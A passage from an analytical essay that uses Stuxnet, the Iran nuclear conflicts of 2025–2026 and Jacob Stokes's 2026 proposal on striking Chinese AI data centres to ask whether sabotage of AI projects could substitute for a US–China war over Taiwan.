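| Institute for Science and International Security, 2011 | Slower expansion of the plant in 2010, but no delay in building up the uranium stockpile |
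| Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute | At best a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment |
| Barzashka | Inconclusive evidence of damage, and possibly a net benefit to Iran |

Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises Barzashka's argument that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, and so may have encouraged it to improve its security. Nobody knows how soon Iran would have found those weaknesses by itself, so the size of this benefit is also a guess.

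A delay of a few months to about a year seems best supported. Even the administration's estimate of two years is shorter than the time between the loss of the centrifuges and the first nuclear agreement with Iran, an interim deal in November 2013.

### Near misses, killings and the 2015 agreement

Israel considered attacking Iran throughout this period. In Bush's last year in office, it asked the United States for bunker-busting bombs, and Bush refused. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli defence minister, wrote that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered an attack three times during Obama's presidency and came closest in 2012. American war games concluded that an Israeli attack would draw in the United States. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The New York Times that before the nuclear talks the United States and Iran were closer to war than at any time since 1979.

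Sabotage also included killing several Iranian nuclear scientists. Most observers assume the assassins worked for Israel. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, publicly condemned the killings without naming Israel.

Iran retaliated, but in ways that did not lead to war. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describes a 2012 cyberattack that destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, followed by attacks that disrupted American banks. Some analysts see these attacks as revenge for Stuxnet, though the bank attacks may have been a response to sanctions.

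In 2015 Iran agreed to dismantle much of its nuclear programme. It shipped out 98% of its nuclear fuel and kept 5,060 centrifuges running. Although Iran was complying, President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then expanded its programme again.

More sabotage followed. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an explosion at Natanz in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. In April 2021 another explosion and a blackout damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons, which its president called a response to the attack. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

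### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing first. Netanyahu said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. The United States joined the attack nine days later, and Trump said the objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

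The 12-day campaign did far more damage than sabotage ever had. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But it left the attackers with less information. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) adds that the agency cannot determine the current size or location of the uranium stockpile. The United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Before it lets inspectors in, Iran wants the agency to agree rules for facilities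 that another country has attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other. Iran's nuclear programme was vulnerable, but attacking it made it much less visible. Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. By February 2026 he was saying that Iran had restarted it, and inspectors could not determine whether it had.

The 2026 war began while the two governments were still negotiating over the nuclear programme. American officials gave many reasons for it:

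- They wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.
- They also wanted to destroy its missiles and navy, and to end its support for armed groups abroad.
- Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government, which had killed thousands of protesters in January.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would then have hit American bases.

Rubio argued that the war was pre-emptive, but Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said he had seen no evidence that Iran was about to strike first. Officials' fears about missiles were a more clearly preventive reason for war, since the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought Iran would need until at least 2035 to build one that could reach the United States. In April Trump said he did not care about Iran's enriched uranium because it was so far underground, which makes it hard to treat the nuclear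 programme as his main reason for fighting.

The attack of June 2025 is therefore a better test of whether sabotage can avert a preventive war. Both attackers said their main reason was the nuclear programme, which they had spent years sabotaging.

### The case that sabotage bought time for diplomacy

On one reading, sabotage postponed an Israeli attack long enough for the United States to negotiate the 2015 agreement. This is true only if Israel was close to attacking, the sabotage helped to hold it back, and the extra time contributed to the agreement.

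The first of these is well supported. Obama, Barak and Morell all describe a serious risk of war, and they had no obvious reason to coordinate their accounts.

The evidence that sabotage held Israel back is weaker. Israel came closest to attacking in 2012, about two years after Iran's largest known loss of centrifuges. It also had other reasons to hold back, since it lacked the bombs for an effective strike and knew that Washington opposed one. Sabotage may have mattered more between 2008 and 2010, when Israeli officials could see the damage and hope for more. American officials said that one aim of the sabotage was to reassure Israel, but they cannot know what Israel would have done without it.

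The New York Times reports that many of Obama's aides thought the sabotage had played a critical role in bringing about the nuclear agreement, partly because it showed Iranian leaders how deeply foreign agents had penetrated the programme. But sanctions had also cut Iran's oil exports by more than half. The Cato Institute points out that Iran offered to accept intrusive inspections in 2003, when it had only 164 centrifuges running, and agreed in 2010 to send uranium abroad before it knew what Stuxnet was. Iran was apparently willing to bargain before the sabotage hurt it, so the delay it caused probably did more to keep Israel patient than to change Iranian leaders' minds.

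An incident in 2019 gives this reading some further support. After attacks on oil tankers and an American drone, Trump rejected an air strike on Iran, and on the same day American forces carried out a cyberattack on its missile systems. Aanonsen says several scholars treat such operations as a substitute for force or a way to release pressure. She objects that a cyberattack can substitute for force only if politics and leaders' beliefs about its usefulness allow it to. The bombing of 2025, which came after her chapter, strengthens her point, because the attackers could still hack Iran and bombed it anyway.

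Another doubt comes from Lindsay, who concludes from Stuxnet that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. This suggests that governments often choose them when they would not have gone to war. In the earlier model of waiting, sabotage and war, such a government would have waited if it had not chosen sabotage, so sabotage can only add to the risk.

### The case that sabotage pushed Iran further

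The opposite reading is that sabotage led to the war by making Iran bury and expand its programme. This is right only if Iran expanded the programme because of the sabotage and was attacked because of the expansion.

The rise in output during the Stuxnet attacks fits this reading. Trita Parsi, who has interviewed Iranian officials and is cited by the Cato Institute, makes a similar argument, that Iran deliberately expanded its programme to show that pressure would not work without concessions. The clearest example is the decision to enrich uranium to 60% straight after the 2021 attack, because Iran itself linked the two. Uranium at that level needs much less further enrichment to become bomb fuel, so the attack may have brought Iran closer to a weapon even though it broke centrifuges.

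But Iran had put Natanz underground before Stuxnet existed, presumably because it feared air strikes. Its president had also talked of installing 50,000 centrifuges, so Iran planned to expand the programme whether or not anyone interfered. If sabotage was the main cause of the expansion, it is hard to explain why Iran cut the programme back sharply under the 2015 nuclear agreement, after years of attacks, and expanded it again only after the United States left the agreement in 2018. The withdrawal probably did more to enlarge the programme than any act of sabotage.

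The first reading is more convincing for the years before 2015, when sabotage could give negotiators more time. The second reading fits the years after 2018 better. Sabotage could still break machines, but there was little prospect of a lasting agreement, so Iran had less reason to hold back after an attack.

### Postponing a war and replacing it

A limited option such as sabotage replaces a war only if the reason to fight has gone by the time the damage wears off; otherwise it just postpones the war. About 13 years passed between 2012, when Israel had come closest to attacking, and the bombing of 2025. The sabotage set Iran back by about a year, so the damage alone cannot explain most of that gap. The 2015 nuclear agreement, which the sabotage may have helped to bring about, explains more of it.

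Postponing a war is valuable in itself, because people live in peace for longer and leaders can change their minds. But a delay replaces a war only if something else happens in the meantime. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak. According to a chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment, the raid set Saddam Hussein back without ending his ambitions, and his rebuilt programme moved so slowly that he had no nuclear weapon with which to threaten the coalition that drove him out of Kuwait in 1991. The delay mattered because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait before it could finish a weapon.

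A settlement is a better way for the delay to end. Suppose a government sabotages its rival once a year and each operation costs the rival a year. Each one has a 5% chance of starting a war, and in any year that stays peaceful there is a 20% chance of a settlement that lasts. After five years:

- there is a 59% chance that a settlement has replaced the war;
- there is a 16% chance that sabotage has started one;
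- there is a 25% chance that the government faces the same choice as at the beginning.

If no lasting settlement is possible, the same five operations have a 23% chance of starting a war and otherwise only postpone it. The value of sabotage therefore depends largely on the chance of a settlement, which sabotage may reduce. For AI, Barnett and Scher list as an open question what could turn a regime of sabotage threats into a verified agreement. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression and sharing the benefits of AI.

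The 2015 agreement was a settlement of this kind, with inspections and economic benefits for Iran. The United States, the stronger state, abandoned it in less than three years while Iran was complying, and later attacked Iran. Writers on the commitment problem usually worry that the rising state will break its word. Chinese leaders considering restraint over Taiwan in exchange for limits on American AI would have to ask whether the next president would respect those limits.

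Time also made an attack easier. Israel spent years developing its own means of striking Iran, and by 2025 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to threaten Israel. Israel was worried about Iran's nuclear progress, but unlike the declining state in Powell's model, it was becoming more likely to win a conventional war. It could therefore wait at first, but it had less reason to keep waiting once its position had improved.

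China is in a similar position over Taiwan. If sabotage held back American AI for five years without a settlement, China might find the island easier to invade. But an invasion would then do less to slow American AI, because more chip production would have moved elsewhere. The delay could therefore remove the AI motive for war while making a war for unification more tempting.

### How a conflict between the United States and China would differ

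Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could bomb its nuclear plants without risking nuclear retaliation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so bombing each other's AI projects would be more dangerous. Sabotage might therefore postpone a war between them for longer than it did with Iran.

The attackers were also far stronger than Iran. Iran's retaliation for Stuxnet was mild, perhaps because it expected to lose any larger fight. An American president who discovered that China had crippled a leading AI project would have less reason to be cautious. Lindsay concludes that cyberattacks slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones. Taiwan would benefit only if Chinese sabotage of American AI worked, but if Lindsay is right, it would probably achieve less than American sabotage of Iran did.

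The United States could also reassure Israel by letting it help with the sabotage and see the results. Taiwan has no obvious equivalent, because Beijing would be both the saboteur and the government deciding whether to go to war, and would have to judge the damage itself. In Iran, inspectors counted the centrifuges every few months, and experts still disagreed about whether the delay was closer to nothing or to two years. China would know even less, because it would have no inspectors in American data centres.

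Finally, Iran's programme did not depend on supplies from a disputed territory, so the saboteurs had no equivalent of Taiwan to seize or blockade and concentrated on the programme itself. When open war came in 2026, however, Iran attacked targets in neighbouring Gulf states, including data centres, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. It could not match the United States militarily, so it used a nearby chokepoint on which the rest of the world depended. Taiwan would be the nearest equivalent for a Chinese government that could not reach American data centres.

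## The 2026 proposal to prepare strikes on Chinese AI facilities

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes suggests that the United States work out when it would use force against a Chinese AI programme. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August, six months after the war with Iran began. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme. He worries that China might reach AGI first, so he treats the United States as the country considering sabotage. The opposite case, in which China considers sabotaging American AI, matters more for Taiwan, but the reactions to his proposal give some idea of whether a military strike on AI could stay limited.

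### What Stokes recommends

Stokes formally recommends that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. RAND already runs similar exercises, in which participants act as the president's top national security advisers during an AI crisis. Stokes also wants officials to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with China. These recommendations are milder than headlines such as WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) suggest.

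Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, only one has it, or both do. American models are months ahead, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough from its work on robots and other AI that acts in the physical world. If it did, he would have Washington consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reports that these include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

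The milder options are diplomacy, espionage and cyber operations. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If China got AGI anyway, Stokes would have the United States steal or reverse-engineer it. He thinks China's alleged thefts would justify this, but admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets.

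Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez. He also writes that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. At an online event on 3 September, he nevertheless urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

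Parts of Stokes's analysis weaken the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which could prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. And he warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. A president could therefore be asked to risk a war over a system that nobody could clearly identify and that might not shift the balance of power much. The tracking Stokes recommends would help identify such a system but would not resolve the doubt about its effect on the balance of power.

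Stokes does not mention Taiwan in the summary or introduction, although he has co-written other CNAS studies about a crisis over the island. Readers have to infer how a strike on mainland China might affect Taiwan.

### Objections in Washington and replies from China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, warned that a strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He also thought it extremely reckless to attack them over how China might or might not use them in future. Stokes had already conceded the danger of war, but he does not appear to have publicly answered Hartung's second point. That point is harder to answer, because a preventive strike has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. Even if better intelligence revealed what a data centre was training, Washington could not know what Beijing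 would do with the result.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (May 2025), Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, called talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and said it was taking hold in capitals around the world. He is one of the few people to mention such attacks and a war over Taiwan in the same passage.

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded to Stokes's report. Guancha commented that a think tank's report is not American policy but still poisons the atmosphere, and that technological competition does not justify war. In Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety.

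The most detailed reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said China should first attack American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and also hit the United States itself with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, because he sees them as the final card in any confrontation.

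Hu wrote as a private citizen and noted that officials in both countries avoid such hypotheticals in public. He risked nothing by making threats, and Chinese leaders facing the American nuclear arsenal might well choose something milder. But they would be choosing in front of a public that had heard arguments like his. Hu also does not discuss the danger that Americans who saw a long-range missile coming could not know whether it was nuclear, a point Delaney made about Chinese options.

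Hu says he does not want a war. He thinks the United States might risk a strike if it believed China would not retaliate, so he wants to make retaliation certain. Stokes's readers could similarly conclude that China might risk a strike if it believed the United States would not retaliate.

### Whether a strike could stay limited

An attacker can try to keep a strike limited by choosing a single remote site, warning the staff and announcing that the operation is over, but the victim can still choose to continue the conflict.

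Hendrycks and colleagues argue that remote sites should help in principle, and China seems to be choosing them for its own reasons. In a second article, *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026), Hu cites American reports that China is building large data centres in the sparsely populated north and north-west. But the retaliation he proposes does not depend on how many people a strike kills, because he objects to any attack on the mainland.

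Restraint in choosing targets also has a drawback, since a limited strike would probably be ineffective. In the 2026 model of attacks on computing power, a strike small enough to look limited causes too little delay to be worth the risk.

Covert sabotage is easier for both sides to contain than strikes are. The comparison below rests on inference, since neither country is known to have used either against the other's AI projects.

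| | Strike on the mainland | Covert sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | The attack is public at once, and everyone knows who did it | Engineers may take it for a fault, and officials can keep a discovery quiet |
| Pressure to retaliate | High, because a government that did nothing would look weak at home | Lower, because leaders can respond later, in secret or not at all |
| Forces around Taiwan | Both sides would probably put them on alert, and American bases in the region could come under attack | They become involved mainly if someone discovers the sabotage during a crisis |

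The last row matters most for Taiwan. The American bases that Hu wants to attack first include those in the island chains off China's coast, and the United States would rely on many of the same bases to defend Taiwan. If China damaged them in retaliation for a strike, it would have a better chance of taking the island than before the strike. American commanders would know this and might send reinforcements, which Chinese commanders could interpret as preparation for another attack.

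American preparations could cause trouble even earlier. Aircraft and ships gathering for a strike on the mainland would look much like forces gathering to intervene in the Taiwan Strait, while a cyber operation requires no such movement.

Covert action also has some connection to Taiwan. According to an American press report, Chinese officials indicated at a December 2024 meeting that China had carried out cyberattacks on American infrastructure because of American military support for Taiwan. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), issued that April, called the story complete disinformation. If the report was accurate, China was already using cyber operations to send messages about Taiwan, and American officials could suspect the same motive if they found sabotage in an AI laboratory.

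Beijing has so far responded only verbally to reports of American cyber plans. In March 2026, journalists reported that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools that would search Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) that the United States had long been the main source of instability in cyberspace. This response fits Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but it is weak evidence because looking for weaknesses does much less harm than wrecking a project worth billions of dollars.

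### When a government would choose a strike

Adding a strike to the earlier model of waiting, sabotage and war shows that a government should rarely prefer one. As before, the government loses 100 from domination, 30 from war and 8 + 32*p* from covert sabotage, where *p* is the chance that waiting ends in domination. If a strike carries an immediate loss of 5, has a 50% chance of escalating to war, and otherwise removes 70% of the threat, a little more than sabotage does, its expected loss is 5 + 15 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 100*p*, or 20 + 15*p*.

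With these invented numbers, a strike is never the best choice, because a government worried enough to prefer one to sabotage would prefer a war that eliminated the whole programme. If *p* is 0.5, the expected loss is 24 from sabotage and 27.5 from a strike. If *p* is 0.8, the expected loss is 33.6 from sabotage, 32 from a strike and 30 from war.

If covert sabotage is impossible, perhaps because the rival's security is too good, a strike is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.24 and 0.67. Between 0.30 and 0.67, it replaces a certain war with an even chance of one, so it can in principle substitute for war. Between 0.24 and 0.30, it replaces peace with an even chance of war.

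But if the harm from war is set at a more realistic 90, a government without covert options would strike once *p* passed about 0.59. If it could not strike, it would not go to war until *p* reached 0.90. Between those values, the strike would add a 50% chance of war, so the substitution claim is much weaker for missiles than for malware.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its war with the United States. Although Iran is far weaker than the United States, it could reach an American company's computers, at least those close to its own territory. This supports MAIM's assumption that data centres are hard to protect.

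It also makes Hu's threat against American data centres in the Asia-Pacific more plausible. China has far more missiles than Iran, and in the 2026 model, the reasons to doubt a Chinese attack apply mainly to sites in the United States. The more American companies build abroad, the more of their computing power China could hit without attacking American soil, although it would then be attacking a third country.

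Analysts soon treated such sites as a military problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. In *Foreign Policy* in April, the scholars Hamid Dahouei and Arash Reisinezhad described the conflict as a war on AI. They argued that money, technology and American security commitments could not offset the region's geopolitical dangers, according to a digest by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

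None of this tests whether sabotage can replace a war. A test would require a government that was close to starting a war over a rival's AI, attacked a data centre instead, and then stayed at peace. Iran and the United States were already at war when Iran bombed Amazon's sites, so the bombing could not have replaced a large war and could hardly have started one.

The attacks also had a different purpose from the one Stokes considers. Iran was punishing the United States and its Gulf partners, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from building AGI at Amazon's centres, which belong to a commercial cloud business. MAIM, by contrast, relies on making a particular project fail. A punitive attack can succeed even if the company moves its customers elsewhere within days, but an attack meant to stop AGI would fail if the work could be moved as easily.

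### Credibility and provocation

Preparing for strikes makes the threat more credible in one respect. A government that has never worked out what it would need to know, or who would decide, is unlikely to act during the few weeks or months that a breakthrough might allow. But credibility also depends on whether leaders would accept the consequences of a strike, which planning does not reduce. Planning may even make leaders less willing to act. In 1964 the State Department's careful study of ways to attack China's nuclear plants supplied most of the arguments against doing so, and Stokes's exercise could likewise produce arguments against striking.

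A threat can provoke China without being credible enough to deter it. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to China, and an American strike would destroy the project and inflict a further loss of 200. China expects to gain by continuing as long as it thinks the chance of a strike is below one in three. If American planning raises its estimate from 10% to 20%, China still continues, but it has more reason to bury its data centres and prepare to hit back.

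Chinese readers saw Stokes's report alongside other signs of American alarm. According to Hu, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. The same day, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced more spying on China and described private Chinese firms in AI, chips and biotechnology as legitimate targets. Hu thinks the report shows what American strategists would be willing to do, though he does not claim that the think tank speaks for the government. He urges China to prepare for the most extreme measures.

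Diplomacy might make planning less provocative, because Washington could tell Beijing privately which developments would alarm it most. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), reported that the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety when the argument over Stokes's report broke out. Stokes expected the talks to be constructive at best. A private warning would also work only if American officials could specify what worried them, which is difficult while nobody agrees on how to recognise AGI.

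Public planning of this kind therefore makes the threat more credible, but at present it probably adds more provocation than credibility. It also does little to support the claim that sabotage threats could substitute for preventive war over Taiwan. A plan to strike Chinese data centres gives Washington an alternative to a larger war against China, but it gives Beijing no way to slow American AI short of attacking Taiwan. Hu has asked Chinese think tanks to respond with their own plans. If they follow his list, those plans will start with the American bases nearest to Taiwan.
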